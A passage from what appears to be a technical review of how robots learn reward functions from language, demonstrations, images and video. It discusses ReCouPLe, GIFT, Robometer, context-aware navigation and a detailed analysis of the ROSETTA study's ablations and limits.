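φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The method divides the reward into two parts, φ∥ · θ and φ⊥ · θ. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the first part to the person's choice between two runs. The stricter of two versions also penalizes any difference in the second part between those runs. Another term prevents the first part from accounting for the whole reward.

Suppose, for example, that the first of two numbers stands for size and the second for colour. Let θ = (1, 1), and suppose the reason concerns only size, so ψ = (1, 0).

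| Box | φ | Reward from size | Reward from colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Small blue | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Large blue | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Small red | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals rank the two boxes from training correctly, but they also rank the small red box above the large blue one. The colour values of the training pair differ by 2, so the penalty is 2², or 4. Training can remove this penalty by making the network give both boxes the same colour value. The totals then depend only on size, so the large blue box ranks higher. In practice, the network's numbers don't correspond so neatly to size and colour, and the language model's direction for "larger" may overlap with other features.

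Hwang and colleagues tested this with pairs of simulated cubes in which the larger cube was always the right choice. During training, it was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked new pairs correctly after training on two tasks, picking and placing.

| Method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
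|---|---|---|
| Choices from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Choices from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with a simpler use of the reasons | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy when conditions change, which matches the ratio of 82% to 54% for picking. The advantage was smaller with four training tasks, where the strict version reached 77% on picking, compared with 71% for choices alone, and did slightly worse on pulling, at 86% compared with 91%. With camera images as input, the model trained on choices from a single task got only 17% of the swapped picking pairs right, so it must have been following colour. ReCouPLe reached 71% after training on two tasks and 96% with four.

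Every method in this test had a task description that already mentioned "the larger cube", but naming the right feature there was not enough to make the reward depend on it.

The other headline result is up to twice the policy performance on new tasks. The models learned from 6,000 choices with reasons across three simulated tasks: pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall. The new task was picking and placing without a wall. The two versions of ReCouPLe ranked 63% and 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for a model trained on choices alone and 50% for guessing. The learned reward scored existing runs of mixed quality, and a policy was then trained on these scores. The doubling is impressive, but it comes from only one new task, and the reward is still a poor guide because it gets about a third of comparisons wrong.

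People wouldn't need to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy on the swapped picking task was still 78%. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. However, a program generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments. Real people may give incomplete reasons, or reasons they thought of only after choosing.

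### Learning from few demonstrations

A few demonstrations are consistent with many possible rewards, and a verbal instruction can rule out most of them. In the coffee-mug scene of *Masked IRL*, GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 state variables matter. During training, the system adds random noise to each unmarked variable and penalizes the reward model if its output changes. This works better than deleting the unmarked variables, because a variable that GPT-4o fails to mark by mistake can still influence the reward if the demonstrations support it.

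The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. It achieved good results with as few as five demonstrations per preference, though a single model was learning dozens of related preferences at once and could use what it learned about one for the others.

Demonstrations can also clarify words. If someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they were avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. The test covered only six simple preferences, each about a single object, so more complicated requests would probably be harder.

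Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, study objects that weren't in the demonstrations. In one example, a person packs a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot must later choose among modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. GPT-4o first infers a purpose by comparing the demonstrations with trajectories the person didn't prefer. It then matches each new object to one from training if both serve that purpose. If the purpose is "pack art supplies", the clay is treated as a paintbrush and the existing reward function applies to it unchanged.

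Across four tasks and more than 50 new objects, GIFT was better than methods based on similar appearance or similar wording at predicting which of two trajectories a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on two harder tasks and by 7% on two easier ones. One alternative, GPT-4o without the inferred purpose, often failed to recognize relevant objects, so GPT-4o's general knowledge was more useful once the demonstrations had narrowed down what the person was trying to do. But a demonstration with one paintbrush also fits "pack painting supplies", which would exclude the clay, and GIFT doesn't yet ask the person when the purpose is ambiguous.

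### The objection that language models already know what matters

All of these methods rely on a language model's general knowledge, so it is fair to ask why people need to supply anything. People don't have to tell a model that coffee damages laptops, that stoves are hot or that clay is an art supply. In ALGAE's gridworlds, a language model that chose both the features and the weights without a demonstration scored between 0.72 and 0.83, well above random.

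The model lost points mostly by including too much. When Peng, Li and colleagues inspected its rewards, they found many irrelevant features. The problem got worse in a cluttered room with a real robot, where the model included the robot's position relative to every object. General knowledge produces a good list of things someone might care about, and the demonstration or correction shows which ones this person cares about.

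For personal preferences, the list itself may be wrong. PLGA's test with favourite foods is the clearest evidence, and the papers on ALGAE and FLEX both name this as a limitation. Local facts pose the same problem. If one leg of the table is loose and the owner wants the arm to put heavy things at the other end, general knowledge would not reveal either fact. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and GPT-4o and would presumably make fewer mistakes about stoves and laptops, but they still have no way of knowing that the leg is loose.

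Unusual preferences are less of a problem when the language model only has to identify which parts of the state are relevant. The *Masked IRL* experiments included odd preferences, such as keeping the mug close to the laptop. GPT-4o marked the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant, and the demonstrations showed whether the person wanted the mug close to the laptop or far from it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) go further by having the robot ask about features that the demonstrations left unclear, but both start from a given list of candidate features.

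### Naming a feature and measuring it

When a person says "wet", they name a feature, but the reward function still needs a number that changes when the gripper gets wet. The systems in these experiments can write new formulas, but only from inputs that already exist. ALGAE's prompt for the Spot robot requires a feature that the code can compute from a few positions and rotations, "and no other information". FLEX's prompts forbid properties that the environment doesn't list.

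Many of the successes depended on a measurable substitute that happened to fit the test:

| Preference in words | What the system had to go on | A case where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a ripe tomato (PLGA) | A colour label, with red counting as ripe | A variety that stays green |
| Don't drip on the textbook (ALGAE) | The hand's distance from the book | A dry rag, which could safely pass over it |
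| Keep coffee away from electronics (FLEX) | Distance to objects with "electronic" among their listed properties | A hearing aid without that label |
| Put valuables in the drawer (GIFT) | Descriptions of the objects | A paper ring that the owner's child made |

In a case nearly identical to the wet gripper, a Spot robot carried a wet rag to the bin and had to keep it away from a book. ALGAE did well on this and its two other real-robot tasks. It needed no variable for wetness because the rag was wet in every run. If the rag had sometimes been dry, the robot would have needed to tell the difference. Substitutes can also fail before they reach the reward function. When PLGA failed on the real robot, it was mostly because the vision system detected an object but couldn't describe it properly.

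ReCouPLe has the same limit, even though it takes reasons in free-form language. If someone prefers run B "because the gripper was dry", the language model can turn that reason into a direction ψ. But the data doesn't record whether the gripper was dry, so runs A and B give the trajectory network identical inputs. They therefore have the same φ and the same component along ψ.

To use the request about the wet gripper, somebody has to add a measurement. They could fit a moisture sensor, or use a camera if the water is visible. If the simulator has a position for the sink, they could also add a flag that switches on when the gripper enters the sink and off after two minutes. The person would supply a local fact, the drying time, and the state would supply the rest. If someone dried the gripper with a towel, the flag would be wrong and they would have to tell the robot.

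## The case that images and video can replace code

The reward code for the arm with the two bins reads `self.ball.position` at every step, and in a simulator that variable always exists and is always correct. A real kitchen has no such variable, so an engineer would have to build a system that tracks the ball, the bins and the cup, then extend it whenever the owner mentioned something new. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey reward models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task. They conclude that direct access to state variables is often unrealistic outside simulators and rooms fitted with sensors, because the relevant measurements are noisy, incomplete or missing.

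Using a camera avoids some of this work because nobody has to decide in advance which objects and properties to record. One image can show a stain on a cloth, clutter at one end of a table and the fact that the room is a kitchen. Some things are also hard to describe with variables. For example, code that scores a folded cloth has to track many points on it, and a different fold may need different points.

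Images can also distinguish cases that a list of variables can't. In the wet gripper example, runs A and B had identical features, but if a camera recorded water drops on the gripper in run A, a reward function that takes images as input could score B higher. Whether a particular model would do so depends on its training.

### Comparing images and scoring video

An early method, *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gave a general-purpose vision-language model a short description of the goal and two images from the robot's training. The model discussed how well each image met the goal, then chose the better one, and a reward model learned from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. On six of seven simulated tasks, including straightening a rope, this worked at least as well as choices based on the benchmark's own reward code. It worked better for sweeping a cube into a hole,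 possibly because the benchmark's code gives credit for grasping the cube, which sweeping doesn't require. The model made more mistakes when two images showed similar progress. Images replaced code only in the reward, since the policies still received the simulator's state variables. For three tasks, the researchers also made the robot transparent in the images, which helps a model judge whether a drawer is open but removes the evidence of how the arm moved. A later method, in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), uses ratings instead of comparisons.

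*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a vision-language model of the same name, with about 4 billion parameters, that takes an instruction and a video of a robot. For each frame, the model estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether it is complete. The progress estimate can serve as a reward at every step. Given two videos, the model can also predict which one better completes the instruction.

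The training data contains over a million trajectories and covers 21 kinds of robot. It combines expert demonstrations, videos of people, simulated runs and failed attempts. Progress in a successful demonstration is easy to label if one assumes that it increases steadily with time. Frame t out of T gets the label t/T, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. This doesn't work for failures, because a robot that drops a marker three-quarters of the way through a video hasn't completed three-quarters of the task.

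Liang and colleagues therefore added comparisons, which they could generate without asking people to judge the videos:

- *Different quality.* Two runs have the same instruction, but one succeeded or got further. The model has to choose that one.
- *Different tasks.* Two runs have different instructions, and the model receives only one of the instructions. It has to choose the run that matches, and the other run gets a progress label of zero throughout.
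- *Rewound video.* The model compares part of a successful run with a version that goes backwards, such as frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. It has to choose the forward version and give the rewound frames decreasing progress.

Training minimises the sum of three errors, for the comparisons, the progress estimates and the success estimates:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

### What Robometer's tests measured

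The main test set had 976 trajectories from three institutions, none of which was in the training data. They covered six kinds of body, including human hands. One measure was the correlation between reward and time in successful videos, which is 1 if the reward rises perfectly steadily. Another was Kendall's tau, which measures how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful runs at the same task. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

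The next table shows what each part of the training added.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's tau | Average reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, without failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed runs added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time hardly changed, while tau doubled and the reward gap quadrupled. A reward model can therefore follow successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising failure. Without ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean that about 82% of pairs were in the right order.

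RoboReward-4B, the strongest earlier model on this ranking test, had a tau of 0.50. Robometer reports a 32% improvement, which matches the tau of 0.66 in its text, but its results table lists 0.64, a 28% improvement. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer had a tau of 0.55, so most of its lead came from the new dataset.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer's rewards on a real arm, to improve the behaviour of π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, through reinforcement learning. Success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

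Each of these success rates comes from 20 trials, so 85% is 17 successes. But the gains are large and are good evidence that a robot can learn a task from video without anyone writing reward code for it. A person only had to reset the scene between attempts.

In another test, Robometer had to detect failures in 100 runs across seven tasks. Its average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. Robometer's lowest score was 0.58, for folding a towel. This weakens the case for images, since cloth is one of the hardest materials to describe in code.

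Zhang and colleagues warn against treating all such results as evidence of the same thing. A reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, because the result also depends on how the robot explores and how its policy works. An accurate progress estimate can also be too slow or noisy for controlling a robot.

### Task progress and personal preference

In Robometer's training, "preference" means that one run completes the instruction better than another. If two people watch the same successful run and only one finds it too fast, these comparisons don't indicate which of them the robot should please. The tests also concerned the task, measuring progress, success, and how well the video matched the instruction.

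Robometer's video sampling also makes some preferences hard to detect. The model receives every training clip as eight evenly spaced frames so that it can't use the length of a run as a shortcut for judging quality. If the arm follows the same path in a 5-second run and a 20-second run, the two sets of frames will look almost the same, which leaves little evidence for a request like "move more slowly". Longer pauses or blurred images might provide a clue, but the arm's speed is much easier to read from a variable.

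*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly, pointing out that progress rewards ignore how the robot performs the task. In its method, people compare two full videos along *axes* they can name themselves, such as speed, smoothness or care. A reward model uses the video and the axis's name to predict a separate score for each axis, and it learns these scores by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to one axis at a time.

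Suppose a robot sets a table quickly but roughly in run A, and slowly but gently in run B. If A scores 1 for speed and B scores −1, the model gives A a 0.88 chance of being preferred on speed. If A scores −0.5 for care and B scores 0.5, B has a 0.73 chance of being preferred on care. A single question about which run is better would force the person to weigh speed against care, and their answer wouldn't show how they weighed the two.

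The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded behaviour given its scores on each axis. At run time, the user can ask for high scores on some axes and different scores on others without retraining the policy. Across four tasks with a real arm and two in simulation, the method improved performance by 38 percentage points over methods that used only success labels or one overall choice.

Each score also depends on all the frames up to that moment, so the reward model could in principle learn a request like "pause above the ball first", which a reward based on a single image or state can't express. The video replaces the list of variables, but people still have to supply the preference by naming the axes and comparing the videos.

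### Different behaviour in different places

Images can also help a robot apply a preference it already knows. Someone may want a robot to keep well away from people in a supermarket but take the shortest route through their own kitchen. The positions of the robot, the person and the goal could be identical in both places, so positions alone can't determine which preference applies, but a camera image usually can.

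Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built a system that uses images in this way:

1. A vision-language model turns a camera image into a description of the context, with the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects, their approximate distances and whether anyone is there.
2. When the person states a preference, a language model stores it as a rule in ordinary language, along with the context in which it applies. It can also change or delete earlier rules.
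3. Another language model call uses the current context to select the relevant rules and turn them into four weights between 0 and 1.
4. A navigation policy uses these weights to balance a short route, distance from objects, distance from people and speed.

The reward is again a weighted sum, λ · r, where r contains a reward for each objective and λ contains the weights. Sethuraman and colleagues trained one policy to work with many weights, so a new preference doesn't require more training. Reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are always objectives.

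In an invented example, the robot can take a short or a long route past a person. The short route scores 1.0 for efficiency and 0.3 for distance from people, and the long route scores 0.6 and 0.9. Both routes score the same on the other objectives, so those objectives don't affect the choice.

| Place | Weight on efficiency | Weight on distance from people | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
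| Supermarket | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The robot takes the long route in the supermarket and the short one in the kitchen. The person doesn't have to repeat the preference, as long as the system recognises the place.

The chosen vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified rooms more reliably than objects. It identified the room type correctly in 69 of 70 test images (98.6%) but recognised only 53.6% of the objects. The best of six models recognised 54.2%. A rule about people in kitchens may therefore work well, while a rule about glass bottles may fail because the system doesn't detect the bottles.

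The researchers tested the weights against target values they wrote for 27 scenes. The best language model had a mean error of 0.10 per weight, and the worst had 0.44. The best model's small error is encouraging, but the targets were the researchers' own judgements of what each preference implied.

In the user study, 24 participants looked at images of indoor scenes, said how they would want a robot to move there, and rated the rules and explanations that two language models produced. On a seven-point scale, the rules averaged 6.35 for Mistral Large 2.1 and 6.08 for GPT-4o. These ratings show that the rules made sense to participants, but participants didn't watch a robot act on their preferences, so it is unknown whether they would have liked the behaviour.

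Sethuraman and colleagues tested the behaviour separately, with five runs of a Toyota robot for each condition.

| Place | Preference | Measurement | Without preference | With preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Keep away from people | Distance from person | 1.01 m | 1.25 m |
| Office | Move slowly near people | Speed | 0.23 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| Kitchen | Keep away from people | Distance from person | 1.42 m | 2.01 m |
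| Kitchen | Take the shortest route | Length of route | 3.26 m | 2.96 m |
| Supermarket | Keep away from people | Distance from person | 0.94 m | 1.23 m |
| Supermarket | Keep away from glass bottles | Distance from bottles | 0.94 m | 1.06 m |

Every measurement moved in the requested direction, but other aspects of the behaviour changed too. In the kitchen, asking for the shortest route shortened the path by 9%, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m/s. Judging by these averages, the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, which would disappoint someone who asked for the shortest route because they were in a hurry.

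The system can also react too late. On average, it took 9.6 seconds to extract the context from an image and another 3.3 seconds to produce new weights. The robot doesn't have to stop in the meantime, because the navigation policy keeps running, but at its normal speed in the supermarket it would finish the 2.31-metre route before an image taken at the start could change its behaviour.

Sethuraman and colleagues add that the system may fail if the vision-language model detects a person who isn't there or misses one, since this could suddenly change the weights. They also suggest asking the user when a new preference conflicts with an old rule, instead of using the language model to resolve the conflict.

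### Exact variables and visible evidence

The navigation system combines images with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The image helps determine how much weight to give those distances. This division makes sense because code and images tend to leave out different information.

| What the preference concerns | Environment code | Images or video |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the gripper | Exact | An estimate, which needs closely spaced frames |
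| A ball hidden behind a bin | Exact position | Nothing while it is hidden |
| A gap of a few millimetres | Exact | Often too small to judge |
| Force on a paper cup | Exact, if the simulator exposes it | Little until the cup bends |
| The way a towel is folded | Needs many tracked points | Visible, but hard to score |
| A wet gripper | Nothing, unless someone adds a variable | Visible if the water shows |
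| The type of room | Nothing, unless someone adds a label | Usually clear |

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces, grasp stability or how easily an object gives way. It may miss a failure that depends on these until the result is visible. For "don't squeeze the cup", that could mean the reward falls only after the cup has buckled. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that current progress models may miss precise alignment, slight movements and the first signs that a grasp is failing, and they suggest combining images with data from force and touch sensors.

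Their survey also criticises reward code. A program can calculate exactly what its author specified and still reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables leave out something important. This can happen even when the variables are adequate. In the sweeping task, the code could measure a grasp precisely and gave credit for grasping the cube, but the task didn't require a grasp.

One compromise is to estimate state variables from images. Srivastava and colleagues did this with a camera for their real arm, and their policies from simulation worked equally well there as long as the estimated positions were correct. Existing reward code can then be used outside a simulator, but it receives only the variables that someone chose to extract. If the software extracted only positions, the reward would still not account for water on the gripper.

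## Which preferences environment code can ground

The ROSETTA study provides the most direct evidence on how much of a request a designer can work out from environment code. Srivastava and colleagues labelled people's requests in several ways, including whether environment code is enough to understand them. They also ran the system without its grounding module, which interprets a comment using the last run and the current task.

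### ROSETTA's labels

These are the labels that concern information. The others mostly describe tone and phrasing.

| Label | Meaning | A request that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | Needs the last run or earlier preferences; environment code isn't enough | "other one actually", after "red on top" |
| Ambiguous | Open to interpretation even with that context | – |
| Corrective | Asks for better performance on the same task | "no, get it to the center" |
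| Preferential | Adds to the task or changes it | "Can the robot pick up the other items on the floor?" |
| Goal-related | Changes what counts as success | Light-coloured items in one bin, dark ones in the other |
| Behavioural | Changes other parts of the reward | "go slower, that's stressful to watch" |
| Specific position | Describes an exact or complicated position | "right edge of left bin" |
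| Illegal | Needs edits outside the reward and evaluation functions | Any request to move a bin |

A request is "illegal" if it requires changing code outside the two functions that ROSETTA lets the language model rewrite: `compute_dense_reward`, which gives the reward, and `evaluate`, which checks facts about the scene, including whether the task has succeeded. Moving a bin would mean changing the code that sets up the scene, so the prompts instruct the model to refuse that part of a request and carry out the rest. Even "can it start further back?" would be illegal if the person meant the robot's starting position, which is also fixed. A reward can only encourage the robot to back up before it pushes.

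The request about the other items on the floor has seven labels, including *preferential* and *corrective*. The person was both complaining that the robot hadn't finished and adding an object to the job. The results for preferential and corrective requests therefore come from overlapping sets.

### Requests labelled context-dependent

Because ROSETTA's environment code includes the current reward function, some of these requests are within reach of code alone.

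Environment code can ground the request about "the other items". The robot had just put an apple in a drawer, and the only other loose object in the scene was a soup can. Someone reading the code would find both objects listed and a reward function that mentions only the apple, so they could work out that "the other items" meant the soup can without watching the video. The same goes for "other one actually", since a reward function for putting the red cube on top shows what the earlier request was. If the scene has three cubes, "the other one" could still mean either of two, but it would be just as ambiguous to someone who had heard the earlier request.

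The request about light and dark items is also labeled context-dependent, but it depends on the objects' colors. The scene held an apple, an orange, a baseball and a tennis ball, and the system classed the two balls as light. Common knowledge is almost enough to classify the objects, though an apple can be red or pale green. One image would show which, so no history is needed. The person gave the result the highest possible satisfaction score.

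Another person asked the robot to "try this exact move onto the other bin to the left". The request refers to how the robot moved in a particular run. The code can't show which move the person liked, because the same reward function can produce a robot that lowers the ball gently and one that swings it over the rim.

The label covers requests that need the current goal, an image or a record of the last run. Only the third kind clearly requires information about past behaviour.

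### Removing the grounding module

Without the grounding module, the person's original words went straight to Staging, the module that plans the reward. On context-dependent requests, the average satisfaction score fell from 80 to 68. The annotator was more satisfied with the new video than the old one in 70% of cases, down from 84.6%.

Annotators first said whether they were more satisfied or not, then rated the strength of that feeling from 1 to 5. The score converts these answers to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and each rating point is worth 12.5. A fall of 12 therefore means that ratings dropped by about one point on average but stayed on the satisfied side of neutral.

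The version without grounding did as well as the full system on corrective requests. This fits the view that a designer who only has to improve performance on the same task can rely on the environment code.

But the sample is very small. Srivastava and colleagues compared the versions on the same 30 difficult requests they used for Eureka and Text2Reward, only some of which were context-dependent. The smallest counts that match the percentages are 11 of 13 and 7 of 10. With those counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction more than a third of the time, and one changed answer would move the second percentage by 10 points.

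The extra requests probably also explain why the paper elsewhere gives a satisfaction score of 76 rather than 80 for context-dependent requests. The 76 appears with the results for the main set of 116, while the 80 comes from the comparison between versions. The 68 should be compared with the 80, since both seem to come from the extra set. Oddly, the full system scored higher on that set, which was chosen to be difficult, another sign of how much such averages can vary.

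### Why success rates looked better without grounding

The version without grounding appeared to achieve higher success rates than the full system. Srivastava and colleagues explain that this was partly because that version often left the old reward function almost unchanged when a request was vague.

Suppose the arm with the two bins puts the ball in the left bin in 95% of runs, and the person says "no, the other one". A system that fails to interpret this correction may return the old code, and its success rate stays at 95% because `evaluate` still checks the left bin. A system that interprets it correctly has to train a policy for the right bin and might reach 85%, so it would score lower despite following the correction.

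This also makes the result on corrective requests less informative. When someone wants the same task done better, the system should keep the old success condition. It can do that because it interpreted the comment correctly or because it mostly ignored it, and the outcome may look the same.

Success and satisfaction also differ in the opposite direction. The next table gives figures for two kinds of request and for the two types of environment in the main study.

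| Requests | Success rate | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Specific positions | 60% | 92 |
| Context-dependent | 73% | 76 |
| Environments with direct control of the arm | 89.2% | 76.4 |
| Environments with ready-made skills | 82.2% | 92.4 |

In both pairs, the group with the lower success rate had the higher satisfaction score. For positions, one likely reason is that code can require more accuracy than a person would notice in a short video. Someone who asks for the right edge of a bin may be happy with a ball that stops a centimetre from the target, even though the code counts that as a failure.

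Of the policies people chose, 27% had a success rate below 50%. For the gentle push that never succeeded, Srivastava and colleagues traced the mismatch to three causes, only the first of which is a lack of information about the person. The person cared more about pushing than about where the ball ended up, which their words didn't make clear. The system had set an exact target point because robots usually learn these more easily than a target area, but this point was hard to reach by pushing. The code penalised opening the gripper, but the success bonus was larger, so picking the ball up earned more reward.

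### What the ablation left in place

The fall from 80 to 68 may be evidence that environment code must be supplemented with history, depending on what information the weakened system still had. Three of Staging's four inputs normally come from the grounding module.

| Input to Staging | Full system | Without grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Environment code with the current reward function | Yes | Yes |
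| The request | Rewritten | Original words |
| Summary of the last run | Yes | Not stated |
| Updated task sentence | Yes | Not stated |

Srivastava and colleagues say only that the original request went directly to Staging in this version, not whether the summary of the run stayed in the prompt. If it did, the experiment tested rewriting and provides almost no evidence about history. If the summary was removed along with the module, the experiment tested both together.

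Rewriting is useful even without history. One person asked the robot to push the green cube next to "the pink cube" in a scene with red, green and purple cubes. The grounding module changed "pink" to "purple", which it could have done using only the list of objects. Other comments were long, full of praise or loosely phrased, and the module reduced them to direct instructions.

Staging was also a poor replacement for the missing module because its prompt forbids it to "speculate about what the feedback is going for". The rule is sensible once the request is clear. If the weakened system kept the rule, however, the model had to plan from "other one actually" without guessing what the person meant. It would be unsurprising if it then returned the old reward almost unchanged.

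In the study, removing staging lowered the satisfaction score by 22.2% across all requests, although staging only turns the request into a plan and adds no facts about the person or the run. The fall from 80 to 68 is smaller, at 15%, so a drop of that size can come from giving the model less help with its reasoning, even when no information is lost.

However, the experiment could understate the value of history. The weakened system still had some history in the form of the current reward function, and a system with only the code for the scene might have done worse.

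A better test would keep the rewriting but base it only on the code and the comment. If satisfaction stayed near 80, the gain would be due to the rewriting, whereas a fall to 68 would mean it was due to the record of the run and the task.

### Missing information and weak models

ROSETTA uses GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024. A better model would fix only some of its failures. As with the two bins, no model can be right every time if situations that call for different rewards produce the same prompt.

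Environment code cannot ground "Try this exact move" when the prompt has no record of the run. The same reward function could produce a gentle placement or a careless one, and a person could say the same words after either.

By contrast, the stray offset that ROSETTA passed from one reward function to the next was poor coding, since the prompt contained everything needed to spot the mistake. The code set the target for picking up an apple 0.1 above the apple's centre, in a scene where objects are only about 0.05 high. The robot still learned the first task, thanks to a correct success condition and some luck. In the next round, it kept reaching for the apple without lowering the gripper far enough, and both the success rate and the satisfaction score were zero.

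Exact positions are mostly a problem of reasoning too. For "right edge of left bin", the description of the scene says that the bins are 0.16 wide and the ball has a radius of 0.02. The edge is 0.08 from the bin's centre, and the ball's centre has to stay 0.02 inside it, so the target is

0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06

to the right of the bin's centre, or slightly less to allow for the wall. In this scene the y-coordinate increases to the left, so the code should subtract 0.06 from it.

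That last step requires information that people easily overlook. In the scene with three cubes, y increases to the right instead, and the description specifies that directions are from the viewer's perspective. One such sentence settles whose left is meant, at least if the person making the request sees the scene from the same side. But ROSETTA's prompts for the ball-pushing scene are inconsistent, since the description for the grounding module puts left and right on the x-axis, while the instructions for checking the code put them on the y-axis. A stronger model might detect the conflict, but it would need an image or a simulator test to determine which axis is correct.

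*Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) separates missing information from weak reasoning more clearly, though it studies task-planning agents rather than reward design. The agents received instructions that left out a preference. When the researchers stated the preference, the strongest models made almost no errors in planning tasks about categories. Performance dropped sharply when the models had to infer the preference from a few demonstrations, and accuracy fell by over a third without the demonstrations.

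The first drop is a failure of inference, since demonstrations were available, while the second comes from removing information. Both were large, so better models should help with unclear requests, but they will still need some record of what people do. The paper also found that preferences put into words transferred to unfamiliar scenes better than direct imitation did, which is another reason to think ROSETTA's rewriting step was valuable in itself.

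A current model would probably connect "the other items" with the soup can without a separate grounding module. I expect the gap between 80 and 68 to shrink for requests like that one but remain for "this exact move".

### Pauses and other requests that need memory

ROSETTA's reward code cannot express some requests, even when they are clear. Srivastava and colleagues give the example "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down". In the environments with direct control, the reward function receives no earlier states, so it cannot check whether the gripper has already paused. The most successful robots paused 2 cm above the sphere and did not continue down.

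A reward without memory can handle a sequence only if each finished step remains visible in the state. ROSETTA usually handles a sequence by switching on the reward for a stage once its prerequisites are true. This works for grasping a bottle and then carrying it to a box, because the gripper is still holding the bottle as it moves. It fails for the pause, where the prerequisite for going down is that the gripper is 2 cm above the ball. As soon as the gripper starts down, the prerequisite becomes false, and the reward for going down switches off.

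A counter solves the problem. In this invented code, `height` is the gripper's distance above the ball in metres, and the pause has to last ten steps:

```python
# When a run starts
self.hover_steps = 0

# At every step
if abs(height - 0.02) < 0.003:
    self.hover_steps += 1

if self.hover_steps < 10:
    reward = 1 - np.tanh(50 * abs(height - 0.02))
else:
    reward = 3 - np.tanh(50 * height)
```

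The counter never goes down, so the second formula still applies after the gripper leaves the pausing point.

| Height above the ball | Reward before the pause is complete | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 cm | 0.54 | 2.54 |
| 0 cm | 0.24 | 3.00 |

The best place for the gripper is 2 cm above the ball until the pause is complete, and at the ball afterwards. No function of height alone can rank these two heights in both orders. The reward also jumps when the pause is complete, which gives the robot an incentive to complete it.

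The policy must also be able to observe the counter, so the complete fix changes the reward function, the code that starts a run and the code that determines what the policy observes. ROSETTA may edit only the reward function. A request to pause is illegal under ROSETTA's definitions, and it is also impossible to express without history.

The environments with ready-made skills already have a variable of this kind. Their reward template stores the current stage number, which the policy can observe, and increases it when a stage succeeds. The researchers wrote the template in advance, and the language model fills in the stages. The stage number lets the robot follow an order, such as pushing one cube and then placing another on top, even if the first step does not stay visible.

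### Requests that annotators were told to avoid

The researchers asked annotators to keep within these limits. They ruled out requests that depend on earlier moments in a run. With direct control, they also ruled out tasks with long sequences of steps and asked annotators not to request that the robot release an object, because it had trouble learning to do so. They discouraged asking for several goals at once and wanted annotators to tolerate some jitter. With ready-made skills, annotators could comment only on positions and couldn't ask for pulling.

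Annotators often broke the rule about long sequences because they couldn't tell which requests would cause trouble. One annotator asked the robot to release the ball after placing it, but the robot kept holding it above the bin. The same thing happened when the annotator asked for the corner of the bin. A third comment told the robot to stop trying to go above the corner first and to put the ball straight down, and this worked. The annotator had worked around a limit of the reward code without making anything in the simulator easier to observe or giving the robot new memory.

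People were more satisfied after 86% of requests, but these restrictions mostly excluded the preferences that are hardest to express in code, so the result doesn't show what share of everyday requests a system like this could handle. The study provides better evidence about requests for positions, orders and movements that the simulator can measure. Zhang and colleagues also expect reward programs to work best for these requests, since such tasks break down into explicit subgoals and geometric relations.

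### The least information for each kind of preference

In the table, "tested" means an experiment removed or supplied the information in question, and "argued" means the answer follows from how the reward works or from a single example. Environment code includes the current reward function only where stated.

| Kind of preference | Example | Least information needed | Tested or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
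| Clear goal with named objects | Put the ball in the left bin | Environment code or an equivalent description | Tested, in Eureka and Text2Reward |
| Exact position | "right edge of left bin" | Code with sizes, plus the direction of each axis | Argued |
| Correction to the same task | "no, get it to the center" | Code with the current reward function | Tested, on few requests |
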